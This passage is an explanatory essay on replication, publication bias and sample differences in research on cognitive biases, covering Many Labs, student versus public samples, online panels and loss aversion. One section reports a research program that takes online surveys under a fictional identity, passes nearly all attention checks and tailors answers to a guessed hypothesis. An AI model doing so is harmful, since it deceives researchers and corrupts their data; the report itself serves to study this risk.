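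In the gambler's fallacy task, people imagined walking into a casino and seeing a man roll three dice. They guessed that he had been rolling for longer if all three dice were sixes than if two were sixes and one was a three, although one roll gives no information about how many came before it. The effect was only slightly smaller in the replication.

The sunk cost effect is the tendency to let money that cannot be recovered influence a decision. Participants imagined having a ticket to an important football game on a freezing day, and said they were slightly more likely to go if they had paid for the ticket than if it had been free. The original estimate of 0.23 fell short of conventional significance (confidence interval −0.04 to 0.50), but it was close to the 0.27 that Klein and colleagues found in 2014. This fits the arithmetic above, since an estimate published without reaching significance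 did not have to be exaggerated.

Anchoring had the largest effects. After reading a figure that was far too high or too low, participants estimated the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born in the United States each day. The effect was significant for all four questions in all 36 samples. The designs differ, so the table can't show whether the effect has grown since the original study, but the evidence that it exists is very strong. However, some participants may have taken the figures as hints, since they weren't arbitrary numbers from a wheel of fortune.

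In *Many Labs 2*, a less obvious anchor, the number in a product's name, had almost no effect on people's predictions. In the original study, 207 participants predicted what share of a new phone's sales would be in the United States. The average guess was 58.1% when the phone was called the P97 and 51.9% when it was called the P17. In the replication, which asked about participants' home regions, the averages were 49.9% and 49.0%. A study of 207 people can reach significance only with a d of about 0.27 or more, and the original estimate was 0.30. If the true effect is 0.04, as the replication estimated, any study of that size that reached significance would have overstated it at least about sevenfold.

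In the experiment on feelings and unlikely prizes, 40 participants, the same number as in the worked example, chose between a kiss from a favourite film star and $50. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss, but 70% chose it when they had a 1% chance of winning, which suggested that feelings matter more when an outcome is uncertain. Among 7,218 people, 51% chose the kiss when the prize was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction.

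"Choosing versus rejecting" reports a study of an imaginary custody case in which one parent had both strong advantages and strong drawbacks, and the other was average in every respect. Of the participants asked who should get custody, 64% picked the parent with extremes, and 55% of those asked who should be denied custody picked the same parent. If the two questions were exact opposites, these figures should add up to 100%, but they added up to 119%. In the replication they were 45.5% and 47.6%, which add up to 93%. The original result failed to replicate even though the study had 170 participants, a moderately large sample for its day, so exceeding some minimum sample size is not enough reason to trust a result.

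### Why the classic framing effects shrank

The disease problem showed a real effect in both studies, but the effect was nearly halved in the later one. Tversky and Kahneman found a gap of 50 percentage points in 1981. The later study's d of 0.60 corresponds to a gap of about 29 points, if people split fairly evenly between the two options overall.

Selection for significance can't account for this. With 307 students, any estimate above about 0.22 would have been significant, so a true effect of 0.60 was virtually certain to produce a significant result, and there would have been hardly any nonsignificant results to leave unpublished. Chance is also a poor explanation, because the 95% confidence interval around the original estimate runs from 0.89 to 1.37, well above 0.60.

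The same goes for the other framing problem, in which people buying a $15 item and a $125 item could save $5 on one of them by driving 20 minutes to another branch of the shop. In the original, 68% would make the trip to save on the $15 item, but only 29% to save on the $125 item. In the replication, which updated the prices and products, 49% and 32% would. If the true d was 0.40, studies of 181 people that reached significance would report a little under 0.5 on average, compared with 1.08 in the original.

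Something else must have changed. Participants in the replications read the problems on a screen instead of on paper, as part of a longer set of tasks. Many may also have seen the famous problems before. For a well-known moral dilemma, Klein and colleagues found a d of 1.47 among people who had not seen it before and 1.20 among those who had. If familiarity affects framing problems similarly, it would explain part of the fall but not most of it. Tversky and Kahneman may also have chosen these problems because they worked unusually well. A researcher who tries many scenarios and publishes the most striking ones will tend to overstate the typical effect, however large the final sample is.

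Small samples are a more serious problem for some of the later, subtler findings than for the classic ones. Tversky and Kahneman's groups were small by today's standards, but the effects they reported were so large that a few dozen people were usually enough to detect them.

### What held up across the field

Sobków, Jurewicz and Traczyk (2025) found a similar pattern across the wider field. In *Replications in Judgment and Decision Making*, they reviewed more than 100 replications and classed 44% as successful and another 25% as partly successful. The successes often involved economic games, in which people divide or invest money under set rules, and many of the familiar heuristics and biases. Effects that were hard to reproduce included priming, incidental anchors such as the number in a phone's name, and the "unconscious thought advantage", the idea that people make better complex decisions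 after being distracted.

The effects that failed to replicate mostly depended on something participants might not notice or connect with the question. Those that replicated usually came from changes to information people needed to answer, such as the description of the options. This is only a rough guide, because the custody problem is an exception. The 44% isn't a reliable estimate of the share of all findings in the field that are true, because researchers don't choose studies to replicate at random and may favor results that are famous or that they already doubt.

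Researchers seem to have a fair sense of which results to doubt. Before the results of *Many Labs 2* were known, other researchers bet on which effects would replicate, and the market prices correlated with the outcomes at 0.755.

### Did it matter who took part?

For both Many Labs projects, Klein and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in effect sizes was associated with the effect being tested and how much with the sample. In the 2014 project, the effect accounted for 75% and the sample for 0.5%. In the second project, the figures were about 78% and less than half of one percent. Knowing which experiment people had done therefore helped far more in predicting a result than knowing whether they did it in Padua or Virginia.

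A sample might still be unusual for one effect, so the researchers also estimated how much the true size of each effect differed between samples. In *Many Labs 2* the standard deviation of the true size between samples was close to zero for 19 of the 28 effects and about 0.10 for eight, including less-is-better. That bias had an average d of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.10, so its true size would be substantial in nearly all samples, between roughly 0.6 and 1.0. The answers to the anchoring questions varied more, which Klein and colleagues suggested might reflect how much people in each place knew about Chicago or Everest.

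Small samples can make results look inconsistent even when the underlying effect is the same everywhere. The effect in the discount problem varied no more between samples than chance would predict, yet only 45% of the samples produced a significant result. The median sample in the project had 99 people, which gives about a 50% chance of detecting a d of 0.40. If each team had published separately, more than half would have reported a failure to replicate, and psychologists might have spent years looking for a cultural difference to explain the mixed results.

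The Center for Open Science's *28 classic and contemporary psychology findings replicated* reports that the effects that failed to replicate overall varied little between samples. This is a problem for the common defence that a replication failed because its participants or setting differed in some important way. For 12 of the effects, the original researchers or other experts had named in advance the conditions or people they thought might be necessary. Restricting the analysis to these gave clear support for the prediction in one case, weak or partial support in two and little in the other nine.

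*Many Labs 2* also compared countries. Klein and colleagues used international rankings to score how WEIRD each country was, then split the samples at the average score. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only three of the 28 effects differed between the two groups, none of them in the table above. But the less WEIRD group combined very different countries, and the comparison is much cruder than testing one theory country by country, as researchers later did with prospect theory in 19 countries.

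### More people or different people

The samples came from around the world but were otherwise much alike. In the 2014 project, 33 of the 36 samples came from universities. The other three, made up of online volunteers and paid online workers, supplied about two fifths of the participants. In *Many Labs 2*, the average age was 22 for one half of the tasks and 23 for the other. The researchers did not set out to include many pensioners or people who left school at 16.

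Agreement between such samples is weak evidence about people outside them. In the earlier invented example, rewording a question moves students and graduates by 30 percentage points and everyone else by 10. If nine in ten people in each sample are students or graduates, every sample will show an effect of about 28 points. Thirty-six laboratories would agree almost perfectly, and statistical tests would find no variation between them, even though the effect depends heavily on education and averages 17 points in the whole population.

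In the 2014 comparison of laboratory and online samples, there was no detectable difference in results for sunk cost, the gambler's fallacy or the disease problem. But six of the nine online samples came from universities, so the comparison was mostly between test settings rather than kinds of people.

Sample size and sample composition therefore cause separate errors. If researchers tested that rewording on students alone, with 150 in each group, the standard error would be nearly 6 percentage points. With 3,500 in each group, as in *Many Labs 2*, it would fall to about 1.2 points and the significance filter would hardly matter. The estimate would still be 13 points too high for the population. A small representative sample would be right on average but could easily be 10 points out in a single study. The same filter would apply to it if only significant results were published, which probably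 helps to explain why published trials of nudges report larger effects than large trials run by government teams.

Larger samples also do not show how many people have a bias when each person sees only one wording. In 2014, 86% of the laboratories that tested the disease problem found a significant result, but this figure does not measure the proportion of people who showed the bias.

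## Do students and other adults in the same country show the same biases?

Students and other adults in the same country mostly show the same biases, though not always to the same degree. Six of seven classic effects known from student experiments also appeared in random samples of American adults. The effects were weaker than in students, and strongest among the adults who most resembled students. Another large American comparison seems to conflict with this, since students came closer than other adults to economists' idea of a rational person. The conflict is probably smaller than it looks, because the two studies measured different things.

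### Comparing old studies

Robert Peterson's *On the Use of College Students in Social Science Research* (2001) compared results for students and other adults in 30 meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies on one topic. They covered 65 psychological or behavioural relationships and more than 350,000 people. The results for the two groups frequently differed in size or direction, and Peterson found no pattern in the differences. Readers therefore can't apply a standard correction to student results to predict what other adults would do.

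However, Peterson's method can't isolate the effect of being a student. Different teams ran the student and non-student studies, often with different materials, and a small effect can change sign between two sets of studies by chance. Some of the apparent disagreement between students and other adults probably came from chance or from differences in how the studies were run.

He also found that students' answers varied slightly less than those of other adults, which affects Cohen's d. If a manipulation raises scores by 10 points, d is 0.50 in a group with a standard deviation of 20 but 0.45 in a group with a standard deviation of 22. An effect can therefore look a little weaker in the general population even when it changes everyone's score by the same amount.

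### Seven effects in random samples of Americans

A fairer comparison gives the same task to young and old, and to graduates and people who left school early, within one study. Yeager, Krosnick and colleagues (2019), in *Moderation of classic social psychological effects by demographics*, did this with seven highly cited effects, using randomly selected, representative groups of American adults. (David Yeager later joined Bryan in urging researchers to expect effects to vary.) Two of the seven concerned changes of opinion under social influence. The other five concerned heuristics:

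- base-rate neglect
- the conjunction fallacy
- neglect of sample size, or failing to see that small samples give more erratic results than large ones
- the false consensus effect, or overestimating how many people share one's own opinions
- the ease-of-retrieval effect, in which people judge by how easily examples come to mind

All but the last appeared. Base-rate neglect and the conjunction fallacy are therefore not peculiarities of undergraduates.

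On average, though, the six effects were notably smaller than in meta-analyses of student experiments. Perhaps adults in general are less prone to them than students, or perhaps selective publication had inflated the student figures. The survey's own results at least partly support the first explanation. The effects were strongest among participants who were demographically similar to the students in the earlier experiments. Selective publication can't easily explain this, because participants who resembled those students and participants who didn't took part in the same studies.

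Yeager and colleagues also corrected the earlier student results to account for unpublished studies, using a new method called the behaviorally-informed file-drawer adjustment. The name refers to the file drawers where studies that find nothing are said to end up. The pattern remained after the correction.

To make a correction of this kind, researchers need to know how often results go unpublished, which is usually hard to find out because nobody keeps a list of unpublished studies. For *Publication bias in the social sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits used the records of TESS, a programme sponsored by the US National Science Foundation. TESS runs researchers' survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, so it has a record of every study. Among 221 of them, null results were 40 percentage points less likely than strong results to be published, and 60 points less likely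 even to be written up.

The earlier example of 100 teams studying a true effect of 0.3 shows how such figures help. The 15 or so significant results average 0.80, and the other 85 average about 0.21. If 60% of the significant results and 20% of the others are published, a gap of 40 points, readers see nine significant results and 17 nonsignificant ones, with an average of a little over 0.4. Readers who know the two publication rates can give each published nonsignificant result three times the weight of a significant one, because it represents three times as many studies. The weighted average is 0.30, the true effect.

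The weak point of any such correction is that it applies publication rates from one body of research to another. *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, a follow-up on later TESS projects, found that researchers still tended not to write up insignificant results, but much less so than in the previous decade. Because these habits change, psychologists who tested students in the 1970s or 1980s may have left more of their null results unpublished than the TESS researchers did. Renkewitz, Fuchs and Fiedler (2011), in *Is there evidence of publication biases in JDM research?*, reanalysed two meta-analyses of research on judgement and decision making and found signs of publication bias in both, which may have substantially exaggerated the effects. If the correction was too mild, the gap between students and other adults is narrower than it appears, but the differences among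 the adults in the survey would remain.

### The effect that failed

In the usual ease-of-retrieval experiment, some participants recall a few examples of something and others recall many. In the classic studies, published in 1991, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked participants for examples of their own assertive behaviour. People who had struggled to think of many examples supposedly concluded that they weren't very assertive, although they had listed more evidence that they were. Kahneman praised this research in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* because the researchers seemed able to reverse the effect at will.

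When Yeager and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,323 adults, they did not find the effect. We can learn little from this about how students and other adults differ because, as they note, nobody had replicated the result with undergraduates either. A preregistered replication by Groncki and colleagues in 2021 also failed.

The published evidence had looked much stronger. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined the results of 142 papers and found an effect of about d = 0.4 after correcting for publication bias. A reanalysis on Replication Index, a blog critical of psychologists' statistics (*Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?*, 2021), traced much of this effect to seven results from groups of fewer than ten people. Six came from one unpublished dissertation on 198 children, whose results entered the meta-analysis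 in tiny subgroups. When the reanalysis gave larger samples more weight, the estimated effect was practically zero.

Replication Index also examined 128 tests of the effect in published articles. Of these, 83% were significant, but the distribution of the results suggested that only about 8% would have been if every test had been published. The blog concludes that there is no empirical support for the effect, which is probably too strong. It also lists a few studies with better evidence, including one in which shoppers who recalled a few low-priced products rated a shop as cheaper than those who had to recall many. People may rely on ease of recall when they have no settled opinion, and most adults have a fairly settled opinion of how assertive they are. But for the original experiment, the failed replications with large or preregistered samples are more convincing than the many small studies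 that found the effect.

### Students and the rational ideal

In *Testing the Waters* (2018), the economists Erik Snowberg and Leeat Yariv compared students with other adults on a different set of measures. Student experiments usually test only volunteers, but Snowberg and Yariv surveyed 819 of the 899 undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), a small science university, in spring 2015. The students typically spent 35 minutes on the survey and earned $29.08 on average, part of which depended on their choices. About 1,000 people in a representative American sample took the same survey, as did about 1,000 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small online tasks for pay.

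The survey measured tolerance of risk, patience, generosity, honesty, competitiveness, cognitive skill, and overprecision (being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate). On most measures, the averages differed substantially between the three samples. The representative and MTurk samples were usually closer to each other than either was to the students.

The samples also differed across the whole range of answers, not only on average. On most measures, ranking the samples by the share of people who reached a given level produced the same order at every level, with Caltech students at one end and the representative sample at the other. Snowberg and Yariv conclude that students can serve as a bound on other people's behaviour. They describe students as an upper bound on "normative rationality" because students were less generous and closer to risk neutral, meaning that they judged gambles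 more by their average payoff. Students also reasoned better about other people's strategies and scored higher on cognitive tests.

A bound shows whether the rest of the population is more or less biased than students, but not by how much. Caltech students may also differ from the rest of the population more than most students do, because they are so good at mathematics. For the published version of the study, Snowberg and Yariv added a couple of hundred students from the University of British Columbia. According to the American Economic Association's *Beyond the lab* (2021), these students were also closer to the rational ideal than other adults were.

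Snowberg and Yariv then calculated 55 correlations between behaviours, such as risk-taking and competitiveness, and compared them across the samples. Two samples had significant correlations of opposite sign in only 7% of cases. Many other correlations were significant among students but not in the other samples, which Snowberg and Yariv attributed mainly to measurement error, meaning that the other samples gave noisier answers.

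Noise weakens correlations in a predictable way. If both measures have the same reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, the observed correlation is roughly

true correlation × reliability.

Suppose that the true correlation between two traits is 0.12 in every group. If reliability is 0.8 among students, their observed correlation will be about 0.10, which will usually be significant in a sample of 819. If reliability is 0.5 in the representative sample, the observed correlation will be 0.06, which is just short of significance with 1,000 people. A researcher could easily mistake this for a psychological difference between groups that differ only in how carefully they answered.

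The study also tested whether laboratories attract unusual students. Those who had taken part in Caltech's laboratory experiments were slightly less generous, more risk averse and more likely to lie than the student body overall, but the differences were small. When 97 students repeated the survey in a laboratory with the researchers in the room, their answers were almost the same as before. They were a little less generous and did better on the cognitive tests, but students who repeated the survey online changed in the same ways, so practice may be the reason and being watched seems to have mattered little. Snowberg and Yariv acknowledge that they could not test whether people behave differently because they know they are in a study.

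How reassuring these findings are depends on the purpose of the research. In an interview with the AEA, Snowberg gave the example of discounting, or valuing future rewards less than immediate ones. Students discount less than others do. That doesn't matter for a policy that relies only on people discounting the future, but it is crucial for one that depends on the rate at which they do.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

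Yeager and colleagues found that students and people like them are the most susceptible to several heuristics, while Snowberg and Yariv found that students are the most rational. The findings differ partly because Snowberg and Yariv use "rational" in a narrow sense. Someone who gives money away or dislikes risk departs from an economic model without making a mistake, and neither trait shows whether that person would commit the conjunction fallacy.

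This doesn't explain everything, because the Caltech students also did better on tests that have correct answers. Careless answers may explain more, because they affect each kind of study differently. Suppose that 30% of a sample answer at random without reading the questions, while everyone else behaves as students do. The figures below are invented, except for the 85% in the Linda problem.

| Task | Everyone reads carefully | 30% answer at random |
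|---|---|---|
| Gap between two wordings of a choice | 30 points | 21 points |
| Linda problem: share choosing "feminist bank teller" | 85% | 74.5% |
| Test with four options: share answering correctly | 60% | 49.5% |

Careless answers make the sample look less biased on the first two tasks and less able on the third. A person who picks between the Linda options by tossing a coin is right half the time, far more often than the undergraduates were. Random answers lower the measured rate of any error that most people make, and they weaken any effect that depends on noticing how a question is worded.

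Some evidence supports this explanation. Snowberg and Yariv found noisier answers outside the student sample, and a study of online panels, described below, found larger framing effects among people who paid more attention. But the explanation is probably incomplete. Some effects may depend on knowledge or fluent reading, which vary with schooling. A respondent who doesn't notice that Linda's description suggests a feminist has no reason to rank the statements wrongly. The two projects also studied very different people. Those who resembled students in the random samples were young, educated adults from across the country, not science students at one elite university. A direct test would give both kinds of task to one random sample and record how attentively each person answered.

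If this reading is right, student studies err in different directions for different biases. They probably overestimate how much a change of wording sways the public, but underestimate how badly the public does on problems that require a calculation, such as the mammography problem. The Salzburg students already did badly on such problems, and people with less mathematical training are likely to do even worse.

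### Online panels as a replacement for students

Since about 2010, many researchers have turned from students to online panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys for small payments. Academics use MTurk and Prolific, a British service, the most. Panels are cheap and quick, and their members vary more than undergraduates in age, education and occupation. Snowberg and Yariv cite early work showing that MTurk workers responded much as students did in four experiments on heuristics and biases. In their own data, however, MTurk workers gave noisier answers than students and were still not a representative sample.

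Panels also differ from one another, as Krefeld-Schwalb, Sugerman and Johnson showed in *Exposing Omitted Moderators*. They ran five preregistered studies with more than 11,000 people from ten online panels and a student laboratory in Europe. In the largest study, 6,438 people from all 11 sources answered the same questionnaire, which included the disease problem, the less-is-better effect, sunk costs and the default effect. The default effect is the tendency to stay with whatever option applies if one does nothing, tested here with the choice of whether to be an organ donor.

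No panel produced consistently larger or smaller effects than the others. MTurk and Prolific even changed places depending on the task:

| | MTurk | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Default effect (d) | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Framing effect in the disease problem (d) | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| Attentiveness | −0.23 | 0.25 |
| Experience with the tasks | 1.33 | −0.03 |

The last two rows are standardised scores, where zero is about average. When people split evenly overall between two options, a d of 0.96 is a gap of roughly 43 percentage points and a d of 0.31 is a gap of about 15. A researcher who used only MTurk might have concluded that the disease problem had lost most of its effect since 1981, while one who used only Prolific would have found an effect nearly as large as the original. A second study with 1,057 new participants found the same reversal.

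Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues attribute the differences to four characteristics of the participants. They measured fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, with numerical and reasoning puzzles. They measured crystallised intelligence, or accumulated knowledge, by education and later with a vocabulary test. They judged attentiveness by how long people spent on each task, and experience by asking whether people had seen it before. Framing effects grew with attentiveness and shrank with experience, whereas default effects did the opposite. MTurk workers were inattentive and very experienced, so they showed strong default effects and weak framing effects.

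Inattention would increase the default effect but reduce the framing effect. Suppose careful readers show a default effect of 20 percentage points, and 30% of people click through without changing anything. These people always end up with the default, so the gap between the two versions is 100 points among them, and the average effect rises to 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 100 = 44 points. The same people would hardly notice whether a programme "saves" 200 people or lets 400 die, so they would bring the average framing effect closer to zero.

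Researchers often screen out inattentive participants with attention checks, which are questions that only a careful reader will answer correctly. In the largest study, 64% of participants passed both checks, but excluding the rest did not remove the differences between panels. Adjusting for all four characteristics worked better, but only partly. It reduced the variation in effect sizes by 18% on average in the first study. In the fifth, which measured the characteristics better, it reduced the differences between panels by 80%.

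These findings weaken the claim that some online samples are representative. Prolific labelled two of the study's samples representative because they matched the American or British population in age, race and gender. But demographic variables explained much less of the variation in answers than the four characteristics did, and a sample matched in this way can still consist of people who answer surveys every week. Researchers also don't know how attentiveness is distributed in the whole population, so they can't simply reweight the answers for it as they could for education. The mostly university samples that Klein and colleagues compared probably varied less in these respects than the online panels do, which may partly explain why their results agreed.

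Participants' previous experience with experiments is a particular problem on MTurk. Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues cite an estimate that the site has only about 7,300 active participants, who report having done more than 300 experimental tasks each. *Online panels in social science research* describes MTurk's pool as small and possibly overused, with some groups hard to recruit. Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues had the same people complete 12 tasks twice, the first time as part of a Many Labs project, and concluded in *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes* that repeating a task can make its effect smaller. Undergraduates in an introductory course may be better participants in this respect, since they are more likely to be seeing the Linda problem for the first time.

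### Answers that no participant wrote

Language models have made it harder to tell whether online participants' answers reflect their own reasoning. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero reported that about a third of the Prolific participants they surveyed had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. The share may be lower for the classic bias problems, which mostly ask for a number or a choice and so take less work than writing a paragraph, but probability problems are also easy to paste into a chatbot.

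The political scientist Sean Westwood tested a more extreme case in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025). He built a program that takes whole surveys by itself, keeps up a consistent fictional identity and remembers its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. It could also work out a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that supported it. His results show that such fraud is possible, but not how common it is on any panel.

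In research on biases, the direction of the resulting error is hard to predict. A language model whose training data included the mammography problem will probably give the textbook answer, which would make base-rate neglect look rarer than it is. A program that guesses the hypothesis and answers to fit it would make a framing effect look stronger. Both kinds of answer would pass the checks that screen out careless participants, and because they would be consistent with one another, they would not show up as noise the way random answers do.

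Random samples offer some protection against fraud, because researchers choose whom to invite and a fraudster can't take part repeatedly just by opening more accounts. Real participants can still ask a chatbot for answers. Supervised laboratory sessions prevent this, but laboratories mostly recruit students.

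## Is loss aversion as common in the general population as among students?

Loss aversion is much less common among American adults in general than among students. When researchers offered both groups the same gambles for real money, about half of the public were loss tolerant, meaning that they weighed a loss less heavily than an equal gain. Among students the share was between a sixth and a third. In most other comparisons, students and the public showed the same bias in different strengths. With loss aversion, the groups differed in how many people had the bias at all, so student experiments overestimated how common it is.

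The evidence comes mainly from one team and conflicts with much earlier research, so how far to trust it depends heavily on how the team measured loss aversion.

### What lambda measures

In prospect theory, people judge an amount of money as a gain or a loss from a reference point, usually whatever they have at the moment. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2025), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, use a standard formula for the value a person places on gaining or losing x dollars:

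value of gaining x = x^ρ

value of losing x = −λ × x^ρ

The parameter ρ (rho) describes how quickly extra money loses its appeal. If ρ is below 1, a second $10 is worth less to the person than the first. The loss aversion parameter, λ (lambda), measures how heavily a loss counts relative to an equal gain. People with a λ above 1 are loss averse, and those below 1 are loss tolerant.

Suppose someone can accept a coin toss that wins G dollars on heads and loses L dollars on tails, or do nothing. The toss is worth accepting if ½ × G^ρ is greater than ½ × λ × L^ρ, which simplifies to

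λ < (G / L)^ρ.

If ρ is 1, a person with a λ of 2 accepts only when the possible gain is more than twice the possible loss. A person with a λ of 0.8 accepts whenever the gain is more than 80% of the loss.

| Coin toss | Average result | λ = 2 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win $25 or lose $10 | +$7.50 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Win $15 or lose $10 | +$2.50 | Refuses | Accepts |
| Win $10 or lose $10 | $0 | Refuses | Accepts |
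| Win $10 or lose $12 | −$1.00 | Refuses | Accepts |
| Win $10 or lose $15 | −$2.50 | Refuses | Refuses |

Anyone who deliberately accepts the toss to win $10 or lose $12 must have a λ below 1, whatever their ρ, because 10/12 raised to any positive power is less than 1. This simple test can miss mild cases, since someone with a λ of 0.9 and a ρ of 1 would refuse.

Researchers have often assumed that λ is 2.25, an estimate that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, trace it to 25 graduate students at elite universities on the American west coast, who made choices with no real money at stake. The estimate was the median, and Tversky and Kahneman did not report how much the students differed. Economists still use 2.25 in simulations of financial markets.

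### The same gambles for students and the public

Chapman and colleagues surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2015, questioned them again about six months later, and surveyed another 1,000 in early 2020. The survey company YouGov drew representative samples from its panel. For comparison, 369 students at the University of Pittsburgh took a version of the earlier survey in 2019, and 437 took a version of the later one in 2021.

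The gambles had real stakes, because participants received whatever they won in one part of the survey, which a computer picked at random. To cover possible losses, they started each part with a stock of points, worth $15 in the longest part. Participants in the 2020 survey earned about $10 on average, roughly four times what YouGov usually pays for a survey of that length.

Of the public, 60% accepted a coin toss to win $10 or lose $12, which loses a dollar on average, compared with only 28% of the students. Chapman and colleagues also asked 87 experts, mostly economists, to predict these figures. The experts' average guess was nearly right for the students, at 31%, but far too low for the public, at 30%. They apparently assumed that the public would behave like students. Only 10% of the experts said they would accept the gamble themselves.

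Members of the public were less cautious than students when they could lose money but more cautious when they could only win, so they did not simply enjoy gambling more. When the choice was between a certain $5.90 and an even chance of $15 or nothing, 39% of the public took the gamble, compared with 49% of students.

The gap between the groups appeared with every method:

| Measure | Public | Students |
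|---|---|---|
| Accepted the $10 or $12 toss | 60% | 28% |
| Accepted at least one losing gamble in 20 questions | 64% | 35% |
| Loss tolerant, 20 adaptive questions (2020 survey) | 57% | 32% |
| Loss tolerant, 10 adaptive questions (2020 survey) | 47% | 22% |
| Loss tolerant, 10 adaptive questions (2015 survey) | 55% | 16% |
| Loss tolerant, price lists for the largest acceptable loss | 54% | 35% |
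| Loss tolerant, price lists for the value of a mixed gamble | 42% | 23% |

A "losing gamble" is one with a negative average result. In a price list, a more traditional method, one option stays the same from row to row while the other improves, and participants show where they would switch. Between 42% and 57% of the public were loss-tolerant, depending on the method, so the evidence doesn't support an estimate more precise than "about half". The gap between students and the public was always at least 19 percentage points.

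### How the adaptive questions work

A single gamble cannot show how loss averse a person is, and it cannot separate λ from ρ. Earlier researchers usually gave everybody the same list of gambles, most of which reveal little about any particular person. Chapman and colleagues instead used a method called DOSE (dynamically optimised sequential experimentation), which picks each question in the light of the person's earlier answers. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, in *Online Appendix for "Looming Large or Seeming Small?"*, describe the steps:

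1. The researchers list many possible pairs of λ and ρ and treat them all as equally likely to describe the participant.
2. For every available question, a program calculates how much the answer could be expected to change those probabilities. It picks the question with the largest expected change.
3. After the answer, the program applies Bayes' rule, so that pairs of values that made the answer likely become more probable. It allows for mistakes, especially when the two options are nearly equal in value, so one odd answer does not rule anything out.
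4. The program repeats the last two steps until the participant has answered all 10 or 20 questions, and the final probabilities give the estimates of λ and ρ.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that λ could only be 2 or 0.8 and that both are equally likely. The toss to win $25 or lose $10 would be a poor question, because both kinds of people would usually accept. The toss to win $15 or lose $10 is much better. If people with a λ of 0.8 accept it 85% of the time and people with a λ of 2 accept it 22% of the time, mistakes included, then an acceptance raises the probability that λ is 0.8 from 50% to

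0.85 / (0.85 + 0.22) ≈ 79%.

The starting assumptions favoured loss aversion over loss tolerance. They spread λ evenly from 0.1 to about 4.5, with an average of 2.3, so loss-tolerant people had to give several answers indicating loss tolerance before their estimate fell below 1. This may be why the 10-question version found slightly fewer loss-tolerant people than the 20-question version in the same survey.

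The adaptive method also cannot explain the answers to the $10 or $12 toss, because everyone received it as the fourth of the 20 questions and none of the earlier ones involved a possible loss.

### Who is loss tolerant

Chapman and colleagues measured cognitive ability with nine puzzles, including pattern problems and arithmetic questions with a tempting wrong answer. People who did well on the puzzles were more loss averse. The correlation with λ was 0.20, or 0.17 after adjusting for income, education, age, sex and marriage. No other characteristic they examined had a stronger link with loss aversion, but cognitive ability accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people. In every demographic group they examined, more than 40% accepted the $10 or $12 toss.

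The third of participants who scored highest on the puzzles chose the option with the better average result in 66% of questions, compared with 56% for the lowest third. But the two groups made different mistakes. The low scorers accepted 60% of losing gambles and the high scorers 35%, while the high scorers turned down more of the favourable ones. Snowberg and Yariv's idea that students mark an upper bound on rationality therefore doesn't fit loss aversion well, because students and much of the public depart from the neutral point in opposite directions.

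Among the 138 people in the public sample who were under 35 and had a college education, 31% were loss tolerant, compared with 32% of students who answered the same 20 questions. With so few people, the true figure for this group could be anywhere from about 23% to 39%, but even 39% is far below the 57% for the whole public sample. If the group made up about 14% of that sample, about 61% of everyone else in it were loss tolerant.

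The Pittsburgh students and YouGov's panel members had slightly different incentives, which could have affected their choices. Panel members received points that they could exchange for money or gift cards only at certain totals, such as 25,000 points for a $15 card, while students received the value of their points on a gift card within two weeks. A panel member just short of a threshold might gamble to reach it, and points may feel less real than money. But the young graduates in the panel also played for points, and they behaved like the Pittsburgh students. Chapman and colleagues also found no sign that loss tolerance depended on how close people were to a threshold.

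### Carelessness and other people's money

Careless answers can't account for this difference between students and the public. If 30% of the public had answered at random and the rest had behaved like students, about 35% would have accepted the $10 or $12 toss. Even if everyone had answered at random, only 50% would have accepted it, but 60% did. When Chapman and colleagues removed everyone who had failed any of three attention checks, 53% of the rest were still loss tolerant. Loss tolerance was also more common when the 20 questions came early in the survey (62%) than late (53%), whereas tiredness would have made it more common late.

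Carelessness may still explain part of the difference between low and high scorers. Low scorers accepted 74% of favourable gambles and 60% of losing ones, compared with 65% and 35% for high scorers. Noisier answers would produce the smaller gap seen among low scorers.

Another worry is that participants were gambling with money the researchers had just given them. If they thought of the $15 as a windfall, losing $12 of it would only have been a smaller win. Chapman and colleagues tested a model in which people treated every outcome as a gain. It correctly predicted 59% of choices in the 20-question version, against 74% for a model in which people treated losses as losses. The students also started with money they had been given, and most of them avoided the risk.

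However, nobody could lose more than $15 on a single gamble. A person who accepts a bad bet with $12 at stake might still refuse one with $1,200 at stake, so the result shows only that loss aversion is far from universal for small sums.

Of the people the 2015 survey classed as loss tolerant, 71% were classed the same way about six months later, as were 67% of those classed as loss averse. Loss tolerance is therefore more than a passing mood, but because roughly three in ten people changed groups, a single survey can't show how many people are permanently loss tolerant or loss averse.

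### Gambling, shares and bad luck

The survey probably measured more than how people play with points, because their answers were related to their behavior and finances outside it. Loss-tolerant people reported gambling more recently, both in casinos or online and on lotteries and scratch cards. They held more of their financial assets in shares, though this was clear only among people with at least $1,000 to invest. They were also more likely to have had a recent financial shock, such as lost work or a large car repair, but not a personal one, such as a divorce.

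These links are weak. People whose loss aversion (λ) was one standard deviation higher did about 0.12 standard deviations less casino-style gambling and had fewer financial shocks, by about the same amount. The links mostly remained after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability, income and other characteristics. Risk aversion, measured in the same survey, predicted almost none of these outcomes.

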